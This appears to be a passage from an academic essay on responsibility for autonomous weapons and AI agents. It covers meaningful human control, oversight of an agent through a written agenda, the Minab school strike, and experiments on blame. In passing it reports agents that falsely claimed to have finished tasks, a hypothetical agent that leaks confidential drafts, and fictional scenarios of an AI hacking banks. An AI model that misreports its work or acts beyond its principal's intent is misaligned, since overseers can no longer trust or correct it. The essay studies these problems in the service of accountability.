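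Foreseeing a harm matters because it gives people a reason to take precautions. The foreseen outcome should therefore probably be specific enough to suggest a reasonable precaution that would have prevented what happened. Ruben knew that he might drop his niece, which gave him a reason not to throw her after a few beers. If he hadn't thrown her, she would not have broken her leg.

Suppose tests show that the drone attacks the wrong target on one mission in 200, each time because it mistakes a tractor for a military vehicle. The commander keeps it away from farmland, but it bombs the surrendering column in the desert. The commander could foresee that the drone would attack someone it should not, but took the obvious precaution against the known danger. This is a fair excuse, unless the tractor mistakes should have made the commander suspect others. A commander who knew only the error rate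 would have less of an excuse, because not knowing why a weapon fails is a reason to supervise it closely or ask for more tests.

Criminal law requires more than this. As Saxon (2016) explains in *Autonomous Weapon Systems, Human Dignity and International Law*, the tribunals for the former Yugoslavia and Rwanda could convict people who gave an order while aware of a "substantial likelihood" that someone would commit a crime in carrying it out. The International Criminal Court requires that the accused mean to commit the crime or know that it will occur in the ordinary course of events. An error rate of one in 200 would hardly meet either standard. Saxon thinks commanders are not criminally guilty if they choose and program a weapon reasonably and it attacks civilians anyway, but they cannot escape accountability by being ignorant of what it can do.

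### The duty to check

Tracing can also lead back to something a person failed to do. Angela Smith describes forgetting a close friend's birthday. Fischer and Tognazzini think she is responsible if she never put the date in her calendar, but not if she took every reasonable step and still forgot.

How much people ought to find out depends on where they are. In another of Vargas's cases, Paulina freezes with fear when an alligator approaches her small son in a Florida park. Fischer and Tognazzini think her fear excuses her. They say that if she is responsible, it is because she did not find out about Florida's wildlife before the trip. She would have had no duty to find out about alligators if this one had escaped from a zoo and approached them in Manhattan.

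Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply this to a pilot whose aircraft has a collision avoidance system, which steers away when another aircraft comes dangerously close and coordinates with that aircraft. Pilots normally defer to the system in a split-second emergency but may override it in some circumstances, such as when the other pilot has obviously overridden their own system. If a pilot discovers in an emergency that the system prevents her from avoiding a collision, it is too late to do anything about it. But she should have checked beforehand, or had someone check for her, that she would be able to do what she ought to do. If she could have done so and didn't, her responsibility for the collision traces back to that omission.

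Dan's responsibility traces back to his own earlier choice, but tracing can also lead to someone else. If somebody had secretly drugged Dan's tea, the accident would trace back to that person. A pilot who does all her checks still has to rely on engineers, inspectors and mechanics, and the collision may trace back to one of them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven conclude that designers also have a duty not to make it impossible or unduly difficult for users to check the system. A designer who hides a dangerous setting from the operator breaches this duty.

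Van den Hoven, in *Moral Responsibilities for Systems Development*, assigns both users and IT professionals a "meta-task responsibility", a duty to make sure they can fulfil their other duties. He was worried about people who must decide quickly, using a system they cannot inspect and whose information they cannot judge for themselves. He called such people epistemically enslaved and thought this could relieve them of responsibility for disasters. But if they had a duty to check the system beforehand, their dependence on it is at best a partial excuse.

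In *How to be a responsible slave*, Rooksby (2009) thinks van den Hoven excuses users too easily during an emergency and demands too much of them beforehand. Users may have a choice about how to act on false information. For example, French police officers shot and killed a driver after a computer wrongly told them that the car was stolen. Rooksby argues that even if they had to believe the computer, they could probably have responded in a less deadly way.

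But ordinary users often cannot check a system properly. Even its designers cannot guarantee that it is free from errors, and a user who hires an expert cannot judge the expert's work. Checking might also require junior staff to find out whether their superiors had entered false information. Rooksby therefore thinks that the duty to check falls first on the organisation, which must decide who will do it and give them enough time and training. She admits that this may leave no obvious person to answer for a disaster. This is a real drawback, but we can still ask a manager why they never gave anyone the task, just as we can ask the conference chair why they never assigned a paper to a reviewer.

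### When someone else makes the last choice

If several people contribute to a harm one after another, a later person's choice might end the responsibility of the earlier ones. Under the autonomy doctrine in Anglo-American criminal law, it does if the later person acts freely and intentionally.

Even this doctrine would leave many earlier people responsible. The drone's decision does not protect the commander, because the drone is not a free agent in the relevant sense. An operator who bombs a school because the screen shows a barracks does not intend to bomb a school, so the operator's action probably does not protect whoever mislabelled the building. The doctrine matters more for the designer of a reliable weapon that a commander deliberately uses against civilians.

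*How to Be Morally Responsible for Another's Free Intentional Action* (Blomberg, 2023) argues that the earlier person can be responsible even when someone else freely and intentionally carries out the later act. In one case, Stringer wants Mouzone dead and shoots him. In the other, Stringer tells Omar, truthfully, that Mouzone murdered the person Omar loved. Omar freely decides to take revenge and kills Mouzone, as Stringer had hoped.

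Stringer directly controls only his own body in both cases, moving his finger in one and his lips and tongue in the other. He intends the same death, knows that it has the same 80% probability, and causes it. Blomberg concludes that he is equally to blame for the killing in both cases. Omar is also fully to blame, but this does not reduce Stringer's blame.

The argument is convincing when the earlier person intends the crime, but few designers do. Blomberg thinks that people who recklessly or negligently bring about someone else's wrongdoing can also be responsible for it, though only partly to blame. This could apply to a manufacturer that sells weapons to an army known for attacking civilians. If Blomberg is right, the parents whose adult son commits a murder are excused because they neither intended it nor negligently brought it about, rather than because the decision was his own.

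### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, at the start of the US war with Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). US forces were using Maven, a system built by Palantir that combines satellite imagery and other intelligence to help people plan attacks. Livingstone (2026) reported in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* that Maven included Claude, a language model made by Anthropic.

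The Pentagon began a full investigation in March, but the Los Angeles Times reported in September that it had still not released the findings. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* relays a CNN report that a related review was delayed. Most of the details come from officials who spoke anonymously. Several newspapers have repeated their account, but this is not independent confirmation.

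According to these officials, the school stood on land that had been part of a military compound, and the main targeting database still listed it as a military site. Satellite images showed walls, separate entrances and a playground. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* explains that an analyst noticed changes there in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the targeting database. The Trump administration then demanded an overwhelming air assault, which left less time to check targets. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The units that protect civilians had also faced cuts and never reviewed the site.

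The role of AI is disputed. Officials said some military staff relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. Palantir says it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command, said humans kept the final authority over what to attack. The published reports do not show that AI chose the school as a target, or what part, if any, Claude played in the strike.

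Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* reports that a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, and that the United States has denied the mission's claims.

If people made the final decision, this was not a case like Sparrow's, in which the weapon chooses its own target. But those people may have had no reason to suspect that the building was a school, so it is necessary to look at earlier choices too. The public accounts leave important questions about them unanswered:

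| Earlier choice | What one would need to know |
|---|---|
| Recording the 2019 observations in a separate system | Did anyone know that they would not reach the targeting database? Whose job was it to update the entry? |
| Relying on Maven to notice outdated intelligence | Had Palantir encouraged or discouraged this? Could users see how old the information was? |
| Using Claude in Maven | Did it process information about this site, and did that affect the decision? What did Anthropic know about this use? |
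| Ordering so many strikes so quickly | Did anyone warn that there would be too little time for checks? Could some targets have waited? |
| Cutting civilian-protection staff | Would a larger staff have reviewed the site and recognised the school? |

The people who set the pace could be responsible for the attack on this school even if they did not foresee it. Their responsibility depends on whether they should have expected some old database entries to be wrong, and whether a reasonable check would have revealed this one. Palantir has since built tools to re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies, according to a source in Bloomberg's reporting, cited by Hindustan Times. This suggests that such checks were technically possible, but not that someone should have built the tools sooner.

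### Taking responsibility before having control

The examples so far start with something a person could control, and the question is what that person is responsible for. Van de Poel and Sand (2023), in *Responsibility beyond Control*, argue that people sometimes take responsibility first and try to gain control afterwards. They mean forward-looking responsibility, a duty to see to it that something happens.

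Imposing such a duty on someone who could not fulfil it would normally be unfair, but people can choose to take it on. Van de Poel and Sand cite Greta Thunberg, Nelson Mandela and Martin Luther King, who committed themselves to causes that were initially beyond their control. Taking on such a responsibility is often praiseworthy but not morally required.

Van de Poel and Sand draw on the philosopher Robert Goodin, for whom seeing to something involves making sure that some process will bring it about, checking from time to time that the process is still working, and changing it if it is not. Someone could do all of this and still not get the result. A company might, for example, promise to find outdated entries in a military database before it had a reliable way to do so, and then develop the tools. Palantir's position after Minab seems closer to the reverse, since the company built such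 tools but denies that it is responsible for identifying flaws in the intelligence.

Taking on a responsibility can affect who is to blame for later harm, but it does not create blame for earlier harm. If someone agrees to check the database, others may stop checking it. If that person then neglects the task and a missile hits another school, responsibility for the deaths can be traced back to that neglect.

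## Meaningful human control

Much of people's responsibility for a machine comes from what they do before it acts, when they design it, test it and train its users. The usual demand in the debate on autonomous weapons is that people keep "meaningful human control". Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven gave the phrase a philosophical definition by combining Nozick's idea of tracking with Fischer and Ravizza's account of responsibility.

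### From a slogan to the Geneva talks

Richard Moyes of the British disarmament group Article 36 coined the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013, according to an article for the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law by one of the concept's first authors. Moyes (2016), in *Key elements of meaningful human control*, gives a longer version, "meaningful human control over individual attacks". Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons*, start from the premise that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to use force without any human control. Their second premise is that someone who presses a "fire" button whenever a computer suggests it, without understanding the situation, does not really control the attack. This rules out the easiest way of keeping a human involved, but does not specify what control would be enough.

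States discuss lethal autonomous weapons systems in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), a draft by the group of government experts who prepared the latest decision, uses the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". In its *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026), Human Rights Watch treats this phrase and "meaningful human control" as interchangeable and calls for a ban on systems that inherently lack such control. The experts adopted a final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript (2026). In another transcript, Turkey's delegate says the report's references to human control set no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control.

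The Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports that on 21 November states agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, but did not commit to the binding rules the UN Secretary-General had wanted. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) adds that the experts may recommend whether the accord should be binding. In KPBS's *Killer robots: U.N. talks fall short of hopes for legally binding rules* (2026), Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser to the Red Cross, says the commander remains accountable because nobody can hold a machine accountable. Sparrow agrees that a machine cannot be held accountable but thinks it may be unfair to hold the commander responsible. Whether it is unfair depends on the kind of control the commander has.

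### The tracking condition

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven start from Fischer and Ravizza's account of guidance control. They count a machine, its operators and its interface as parts of the mechanism through which people act. They adapt the requirement that the mechanism respond to reasons into a tracking condition, and the requirement that it be the agent's own into a tracing condition. A system must satisfy both conditions to be under meaningful human control.

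Tracking has two parts. Suppose a commander uses a system to find out whether children are near a target and to attack only if attacking is right.

1. **The system must follow the facts.** If there were children, it would detect them, and if there were none, it would not report any. These are Nozick's conditions for knowledge, with the system as the method.
2. **The system must follow the relevant human reasons.** If the people behind it had a moral reason to hold fire, it would hold fire, and if their reasons changed, its behaviour would change too. For example, there might turn out to be no children near the target, only young men carrying explosives, whom the commander could have reason to treat as legitimate targets.

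A drone that detected every child but attacked anyway would satisfy only the first part. Satisfying only the second is much harder, because a drone cannot reliably spare children it does not recognise.

Neither part requires perfection. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that designers may have to set a reasonable threshold for reliability, and expect this threshold to vary with the system's use. A care robot should respond more readily to signs of distress than a robot in a shop.

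They illustrate the first part with a program that learned to distinguish wolves from huskies in photographs. It classified new photographs correctly, but only by detecting snow, because most wolves in the training photographs stood in snow and the huskies did not. The table shows what such a program would do if someone changed the background.

| Animal | Background | Answer | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
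| Wolf | Snow | Wolf | Yes |
| Husky | Grass | Husky | Yes |
| Husky | Snow | Wolf | No |
| Wolf | Grass | Husky | No |

Testing the program on photographs like the first two would never reveal the fault. To track the difference between the animals, the program would also have to be right about the other two.

The example makes it harder to rely on failure rates, which Himmelreich uses to argue that commanders can foresee the risk of a wrongful attack. A drone that recognised enemy vehicles by the sand around them could do extremely well in desert trials, but a commander could learn almost nothing from its failure rate there about how it would behave over farmland.

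Designers can also satisfy the tracking condition by changing the machine's surroundings. A self-driving car that cannot deal safely with cyclists may still be under meaningful human control if it drives only in its own lanes, where it never meets cyclists.

### The tracing condition

The second condition is that we can trace what a system does to "a proper moral understanding" in someone who designs or uses it. This means that at least one person involved in designing, programming, operating or deploying the system:

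- (a) understands, or is in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects its use may have in the world, and
- (b) understands, or is in a position to understand, that others "may have legitimate moral reactions toward them" because of those effects and their own role.

The same person must satisfy both (a) and (b). Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that commanders will take responsibility for its use. The commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon because they lack training or experience. Together the two groups understand everything required, but no one person understands all of it, so there is a responsibility gap.

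This verdict depends on what "in a position to understand" means. If the commanders could have attended a course on the weapon but chose not to, they were arguably in a position to understand its limits, and there is no gap. If the army never offered a course, a gap is more plausible, though people could still ask the army why it did not.

For this reason, the authors reject Roorda's view that commanders have enough control if they properly follow existing targeting procedures, such as NATO's. They agree with him that a person need not approve each attack just before it happens. But they doubt that commanders can do everything the procedures require, and an order to do it does not give them the ability. Drawing on Saxon, they point out that a general would have to judge whether the weapon could obey the law in that particular place, how much supervision it needed, whether staff could switch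 it off immediately and whether the enemy could take it over.

The condition may also be too easy to satisfy. Suppose a safety engineer knows that a drone cannot recognise a surrender and that people will rightly ask her about it, but her managers overrule her and sell the drone. She satisfies both (a) and (b), although she could not stop the sale. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say elsewhere that tracing requires people who are able and motivated to prevent bad outcomes. This requirement is better, but it adds a power to act that the condition does not mention.

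### Near and distant reasons

The tracking condition requires a system to follow human reasons but does not specify whose. They could be an operator's, a designer's or a legislator's, and they do not have to be good. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine a commander who knows that a weapon cannot obey the laws of war and uses it for an unlawful attack to gain a military advantage. They say that this weapon is under meaningful human control, because it responds to the commander's reasons, and the commander is plainly culpable.

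*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) uses a distinction by Mecacci and Santoni de Sio to identify which reasons matter. Near reasons concern a particular action at a particular moment, such as a driver's intention to brake now. Distant reasons are broader and further from the action in time, such as the plan to get home safely, the duties of a job and the norms of an institution. Several reasons can explain the same movement. In an example that Veluwenkamp (2022) discusses, a car turns right because the driver intends to leave the motorway, and also because she wants to go home, go to bed early and do well at work.

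A dual-mode car, which can be driven by a person or drive itself, may respond to a driver's near reasons, such as an intention to brake, but not to distant ones. In 2016 a driver died when his car, in automated mode, failed to distinguish a white lorry from the sky. The car would have stopped if he had braked in time, so it responded to his near reasons, but it did not respond to his more distant wish to arrive alive. It could have served that wish better by detecting that he was not reacting and slowing down, so more automation can sometimes give people more control.

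### What people want and what they have reason to do

Veluwenkamp points out that "reasons" is ambiguous. A motivating reason is one that a person acts on, and on a common view it consists of a belief and a desire. A normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of an action. If Alida takes an umbrella because she believes it will rain, she has a motivating reason, but she has no normative reason if it is not going to rain. Both near and distant reasons can be of either kind.

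Most work on meaningful human control refers to intentions and plans, which are close to motivating reasons. Veluwenkamp thinks systems should track normative reasons instead. Much of the theory's appeal comes from accounts such as Fischer and Ravizza's, which would fail if motivating reasons were enough. An addict with an irresistible craving still acts on a desire for the drug and a belief about how to get it, but cannot act on the good reasons for stopping.

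The difference between motivating and normative reasons matters when commanders are wrong about the facts. If a commander believes a school is a barracks, a drone that followed the commander's motivating reasons would bomb it, whereas one that followed normative reasons would hold fire, because the children inside are a reason not to attack, regardless of what the commander believes.

But this creates a problem for using tracking to decide who is responsible. Some normative reasons are agent-relative, which means they belong to a particular person. I may have a reason to visit my mother because she is *my* mother. Other reasons are agent-neutral. If the reason for the visit is only that it would make someone happy, anyone in a position to visit her has the same reason. Classical utilitarians hold that all moral reasons are agent-neutral. If they are right, the reason to spare the children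 belongs as much to the designer as to the commander, and a drone that follows it is not, just by doing so, following the reasons of one of them in particular.

Veluwenkamp considers three solutions. Defenders of meaningful human control could deny that all reasons are agent-neutral, but they would then have to reject some widely held moral theories. They could return to motivating reasons, but would then lose the support of theories of individual responsibility. He prefers the third solution, letting tracing alone determine who is responsible. Tracking would still require the system to respond properly to facts and reasons.

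His solution explains the deliberately unlawful attack more convincingly. If tracking concerns normative reasons, the weapon fails to track them because it does not respond to the reasons against the attack. The commander is still responsible, having understood both the weapon and the likely reactions of others. Tracking then becomes mainly a test of whether the machine behaves acceptably, which is close to asking whether it has a control gap.

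### Rules for an AI agent

Baum and colleagues apply the theory to AI agents, which carry out long tasks in many small steps. They imagine the leader of a research group who has an agent manage her correspondence. It handles dozens of items an hour, drafting replies, arranging meetings and declining unimportant requests. She would lose the benefit of the agent if she approved every step, but she could miss what mattered if she only reviewed the totals from time to time.

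Over one week, the agent declines several meetings, each for a sensible reason such as a clash in her diary. But most of these meetings are with students, who tend to ask at short notice, and she cares a great deal about supervising them. The agent also forwards an unpublished manuscript to about six people, each time for a good reason, but together the messages spread confidential work far too widely. No single message would reveal that the agent follows her near reasons but not her distant ones.

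To remedy this, Baum and colleagues propose that she state her distant reasons before the agent starts work, in a document they call a normative agenda. The agenda specifies the agent's purposes, what the agent may and may not do, what it should consider when the rules do not settle a case, and when it must hand a decision back to her. She later compares what the agent did with the agenda and revises the agenda. She does not have to foresee everything, since the pattern of declined meetings may make her realise that students should have priority.

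The system must be able to represent the leader's agenda as reasons that allow exceptions. She may normally want to decline interviews, for example, but not when the journalist is an old collaborator. She must also be able to inspect the agent's work and change the agenda without waiting for the company to retrain the system. Baum and colleagues admit that current agents may not meet these demands, and cite tests in which agents reported finishing tasks they had not finished. They conclude that nobody should deploy an agent yet where such oversight is necessary but impossible.

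They also answer Veluwenkamp's problem about agent-neutral reasons. The reasons in the agenda belong to the leader because of her roles. She has a special reason to make time for these students because she is their supervisor. Even if confidentiality ultimately matters to everyone, it is in the agenda because she belongs to an institution.

This only partly solves the problem. Another supervisor in the same department might have the same kinds of reasons but no control over the agent. The leader controls it because it would behave differently if *she* changed the agenda. Her roles help explain what she should put in the agenda and what others may ask her about, but they don't give her this control.

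### Answering without being at fault

Baum and colleagues hold that the leader is answerable for the kinds of harm her role required her to guard against, even if she did nothing wrong. They call this strict moral answerability, by analogy with legal offences that do not require intention or negligence. A student who missed out on supervision may ask her to explain, and she may reply that the agent's decisions were justified, or that they were wrong but she has an excuse. Blame is appropriate only if she has no good answer.

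The philosopher David Shoemaker objects that people are answerable only if they had an opportunity to respond to the reasons against what they did. If a confidential draft leaks in a way nobody could have foreseen, the leader had no such opportunity when it happened. Kiener replies that the leader had an earlier opportunity, because she could take precautions against leaks in general, which she did by writing and revising the agenda.

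This would also make the commander answerable for the drone that unforeseeably learned to treat a white cloth as a weapon, because the commander had a duty to guard against wrongful attacks and an opportunity to take precautions. But if no reasonable precaution could have prevented the attack, the commander may only be able to say that everyone was careful. The victims' families may still want to hear that and check that it is true. That explanation would not satisfy Sparrow, who wants someone a court could justly punish.

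When something goes wrong, Baum and colleagues look for one of four failures. The table gives an example of each for the research leader's agent.

| Failure | What goes wrong | Example | Who should answer for it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | The agenda is incomplete or unsuitable | She forgot to say that students have priority | The leader |
| Translation | The system does not put the agenda into a form the agent can use | It turns "make time for students" into one fixed hour a week | The provider of the agent |
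| Compliance | The agent does not act on the agenda | It forwards a manuscript that she told it to keep confidential | The provider |
| Inspection | Nobody properly compares the agent's work with the agenda | She never looks at the log, or the log is unreadable | The leader, or the provider if the log is unreadable |

Several people may have to answer for the same harm. If the agent leaks a manuscript despite a clear instruction not to, the provider must answer for the agent's failure to comply, and the leader must still answer to her collaborator. Baum and colleagues say that each is fully answerable, so neither becomes less answerable by pointing to the other. Their account does not settle who should pay compensation, and it covers only cases in which one person is in charge. A drone that passes between several commands would need a more complicated version.

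### Moral luck and the illusion of control

Baum and colleagues accept that their proposal moves moral luck around without removing it. Luck partly determines whether an agent without an agenda acts well, and it also partly determines whether an agenda covers the cases that come up. Two leaders might write equally careful agendas, and only one might meet a case that her agenda does not cover. People could always say afterwards that the agenda was inadequate, which could seem to turn bad luck into a fault.

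They reply that both leaders are answerable for what their agents do, however things turn out. Luck may affect whether a leader can justify the result or needs an excuse, but an omission she could not reasonably have noticed does not make her blameworthy. In practice, though, the unlucky leader is much more likely to have to explain herself, because people rarely demand explanations when nothing has gone wrong.

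A more serious worry is that agendas and inspection records could create an illusion of control. An organisation could produce all the documents a regulator wants without affecting what its agents do. Baum and colleagues reply that their requirements make this easier to detect, because a real agenda contains reasons, not just boxes to tick, and a real inspection looks at patterns in the agent's behaviour. The leader also remains answerable however much paperwork she has. They admit that none of this prevents the illusion.

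Their definition of tracking suggests a simple test. An inspector could change the agenda, for instance by giving students priority over journalists, and see whether the agent's decisions change. If they don't, the agenda is not controlling the agent, however detailed the records are. An agent might respond to one instruction and ignore others, so the test would not catch every pretence, but it is better than reading the documents alone.

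### Following an order and following reasons

Himmelreich presents robust tracking control as an alternative to meaningful human control. His definition is stricter about the link between order and outcome, which must hold in all relevantly similar situations. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require only adequate responsiveness, and do not require that anyone could have prevented the outcome. But Himmelreich's definition requires much less of the machine. The order can have any content and the machine need not respond to any moral reason, so a bomb with a timer could satisfy the definition.

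Suppose a commander orders a drone to destroy a bridge at noon. The commander wants to spare civilians and believes the manufacturer's assurance that the drone will turn back if it detects any. In fact, it attacks whatever is on the bridge. A bus crosses at noon every day, and the drone kills the passengers.

On Himmelreich's definition, the commander controlled the destruction of the bridge and also the deaths, because the bus always crosses at noon. The commander's only excuse is ignorance. On Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account, the drone was not under meaningful human control, because although it followed the order, it could not respond to the commander's reason to spare the passengers. The commander may still be responsible for failing to check what the drone would do, and the manufacturer for giving a false assurance. If the commander and the manufacturer could not have discovered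 the fault, neither account supports blaming them.

Suppose a better drone sets out to destroy a rocket depot. The commander understands how it works and has told it to turn back if children are nearby. A school class is walking past, so the drone turns back. The next day, the enemy fires rockets from the depot at a village.

This time the drone followed the commander's reasons, but it did not destroy the depot as ordered. If a day when children walk past counts as relevantly similar, the commander did not have robust tracking control over whether the drone destroyed the depot. Himmelreich could hold the commander responsible for sending a drone that might or might not succeed. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven could hold the commander responsible for sparing the depot, because the drone acted on the commander's own reason. The second judgment seems closer to what the villagers would want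 to ask, which is why the commander put the children first, and the commander might have a very good answer to that.

Himmelreich could reach nearly the same verdict by describing the outcome differently. Whenever the commander gives the order, the drone destroys the depot if there are no children nearby and turns back if there are. Without the order, it does neither. The commander therefore has robust tracking control over this conditional outcome, and describing the outcome this way is far more informative than saying "the drone bombs some target or none". A machine that tracks its commander's reasons well gives the commander control over more specific outcomes, so the two accounts are less opposed than they appear.

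### The designer's reasons and the user's control

The tracking condition allows the relevant reasons to be a designer's, so a system could be under meaningful human control without being under its user's control. To avoid confusing the two, Veluwenkamp defines meaningful human control as something that a particular person has in a particular context. A claim that a system is under human control is incomplete until we know who controls it.

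Suppose a company builds an AI secretary that favours meeting requests from the company's business partners, and users cannot see or change this preference. The secretary tracks the company's reasons. A user who likes the partners may be content with every meeting it arranges, but it would favour them even if she disliked them, so she controls only whether to use it.

The case would be different if she knew about the preference and could turn it off. By leaving it on, she would adopt the company's reasons as her own, and the agent would stop following them if she changed her mind. A user can therefore control an agent that follows its designer's reasons, provided that she can understand and reject those reasons. A choice between several products might be enough if the products really differ and she can find out how.

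Sometimes the user should not have control over what a system does. A car that prevents its driver from reaching a dangerous speed follows the legislator's reasons over the driver's wishes, and this makes pedestrians safer. But the driver then has less to answer for. If she is taking an injured passenger to hospital and the car will not go faster, the people who set the limit should be the main ones to answer for the delay. Similarly, Baum and colleagues acknowledge that an employer or a funder may dictate part of the research leader's agenda.

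A commander whose drone has targeting rules fixed by the manufacturer is in much the same position as the secretary's user. If the commander can neither inspect nor change the rules, the manufacturer may control the drone when it chooses a target, while the commander controls where and when it flies. An earlier draft of the Geneva text addressed part of this problem by requiring that a weapon's effects be adequately predictable and "explainable to those responsible for their use". The experts later deleted the requirement, and Human Rights Watch asked them in January 2026 to restore it.

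## Experiments on delegation and blame

Psychologists and economists have studied whom people blame in cases such as a drone strike where a manufacturer fixed the targeting rules and a commander decided where the drone flew. They have also studied how people behave when a machine carries out their instructions. These questions differ from the philosophical question of whether the manufacturer or the commander is responsible for the strike.

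### An AI system that robs a bank

In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) gave almost 700 people in the UK and the US short stories in which an AI system hacks hundreds of bank accounts after an exchange with a user called Henry Brown. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how much each party caused the losses, how much it was to blame and how well it could have foreseen them. They also estimated how likely the losses would have been without each party. The ratings did not have to add up to 100.

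In the first study, 50 people read that Brown told the system to "generate money quickly" and that the system decided by itself to hack the bank. On average, they rated the system 80 as a cause and Brown 42. The second study, with about 160 people, varied how much the system decided. In the version where the system decided everything, Brown only mentioned that he wanted money for a political campaign, and the system then set out to gain wealth and influence.

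| Who decided | Brown as cause | System as cause | Brown's blame | System's blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brown chose the goal and the means | 82 | 62 | 87 | 47 |
| Brown chose the goal, the system the means | 51 | 80 | 50 | 74 |
| The system chose both | 48 | 78 | 49 | 73 |

In these stories, Brown is the instigator and the system, which does the hacking, is the executor. In an earlier experiment where both were human, participants generally saw the executor as the main cause. Here, participants saw Brown as the main cause when he ordered the hack. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people think a human executor is free to disobey but an AI system is not.

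The drop in Brown's rating from 82 to 51 could mean that people care whether a user chose the particular outcome or only a general one. But the stories also changed what Brown wanted. He meant to rob a bank when he ordered the hack, but had no crime in mind when he asked for money. On most theories, he would be less blameworthy for that reason alone.

The third study reversed the roles for another 160 people. When the system told Brown to hack the bank and he did, they rated him 84 as a cause and the system 56. When it told him only to make money and the hack was his own idea, they rated him 93 and the system 27. For the same vague instruction, a human instigator was rated 51 and an AI one only 27. A computer's greater need for prompting than a bank robber's cannot fully explain this difference, because participants thought the losses about as likely without the human instigator (41%) as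 without the AI one (46%).

In other settings, people may not judge humans more harshly than machines. In *Cause and Blame Attribution to AI and Human Agents*, Qiao, Belkin and Lagnado asked 298 people about human and AI therapists after a bad outcome. Carro and Lagnado report that the ratings of cause and blame were fairly similar for both.

### Adding a developer

The fourth study, again with about 160 people, added the system's developer. In one story, Brown ordered the hack, and the developer had released the system to beat competitors despite tests showing that it could suggest ways to attack banks. In the other, Brown asked the system for money and went grocery shopping, and the developer had not tested the system properly.

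| | Brown | System | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Brown ordered the hack** | | | |
| Cause | 86 | 54 | 78 |
| Blame | 88 | 49 | 78 |
| Could foresee the losses | 71 | 53 | 81 |
| Likelihood of the losses without this party | 59 | 24 | 29 |
| **Brown only asked for money** | | | |
| Cause | 38 | 73 | 82 |
| Blame | 36 | 68 | 82 |
| Could foresee the losses | 25 | 61 | 62 |
| Likelihood of the losses without this party | 57 | 19 | 28 |

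Participants blamed the developer about as much for failing to look for a danger as for ignoring a known one. When Brown ordered the hack, they also thought the developer was better able than Brown to foresee the losses, although the developer could hardly have predicted this hack by this user. Carro and Lagnado suggest that participants were thinking of a general kind of harm. If so, they agreed with Himmelreich and with Fischer and Tognazzini that general foresight is enough for responsibility, though nobody asked them this directly.

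Participants also thought the losses would probably have happened without Brown, yet they rated him 86 as a cause when he ordered the hack. So ordinary judgments of causation do not seem to require that the outcome depended on the person. This fits Björnsson's view that Suzy is responsible for the broken window even though Billy would have broken it anyway.

When Brown only asked for money, adding the developer seemed to take some of the blame off him. His average blame fell from 50 in the second study to 36 in the fourth, even though the fourth study's story said that he had left the system unsupervised. The system's ratings hardly changed. But the second study also mentioned his political campaign, and the fourth did not. His blame was 45 in the first study, which also left out the campaign, so the developer may have made less difference than it seems.

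In the fifth study, with another 160 people, a language model planned the hack and a separate tool carried it out. When Brown had only asked for money, his blame fell to 28, while the language model received 70 and the tool 79. Describing a machine as two components may therefore make its user look less guilty for the same act. Companies that describe their products this way could benefit without intending to.

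Carro and Lagnado conclude that people see a human as a significant cause if they think that person had even minimal control over the system. The best evidence is the story in which Brown only mentioned his campaign and received an average causal rating of 48. But the experiments did not measure how much control participants thought he had, and no story included a person with no control for comparison. His ratings also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 34, so many participants may have thought him a major cause or hardly a cause.

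### Cheating through a machine

Brown gave his vague instruction without wanting a crime, but people might also give vague instructions because they want something wrong done and would rather not say so. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a game in which participants saw ten die rolls and earned one cent for each point they reported. The real rolls added up to 35, so an honest report would earn 35 cents, while reporting ten sixes would earn 60 cents.

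The first study assigned 597 people either to report the rolls themselves or to instruct a simple program in one of three ways:

| How the participant reported the rolls | What the participant settled | Honest participants |
|---|---|---|
| In person | Every report | 95% |
| By writing a rule for each number on the die | Every report | About 75% |
| By choosing one of three sets of examples for the program to learn from | How much the program tended to cheat | About 50% |
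| By setting a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | The total | About 15% |

In a second study, with 801 people, those assigned to a program could choose whether to use it. About half did, whichever kind of instruction the program took, and their rates of honesty were very similar. The first study is better evidence that the form of instruction changed people's behavior, because its participants could not choose whether to delegate.

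Only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest, so someone who chose at random would have been honest 14% of the time, which makes the 15% hard to compare with the other figures. However, the main findings also held when Köbis and colleagues looked at the reported rolls instead of the proportion of honest participants. They think loose instructions make cheating easier because people need not tell the machine exactly how to cheat. This is plausible, but participants' answers about their moral emotions showed no clear pattern. It also cannot explain why honesty fell by 20 percentage points among people who wrote exact rules, which the researchers had not expected.

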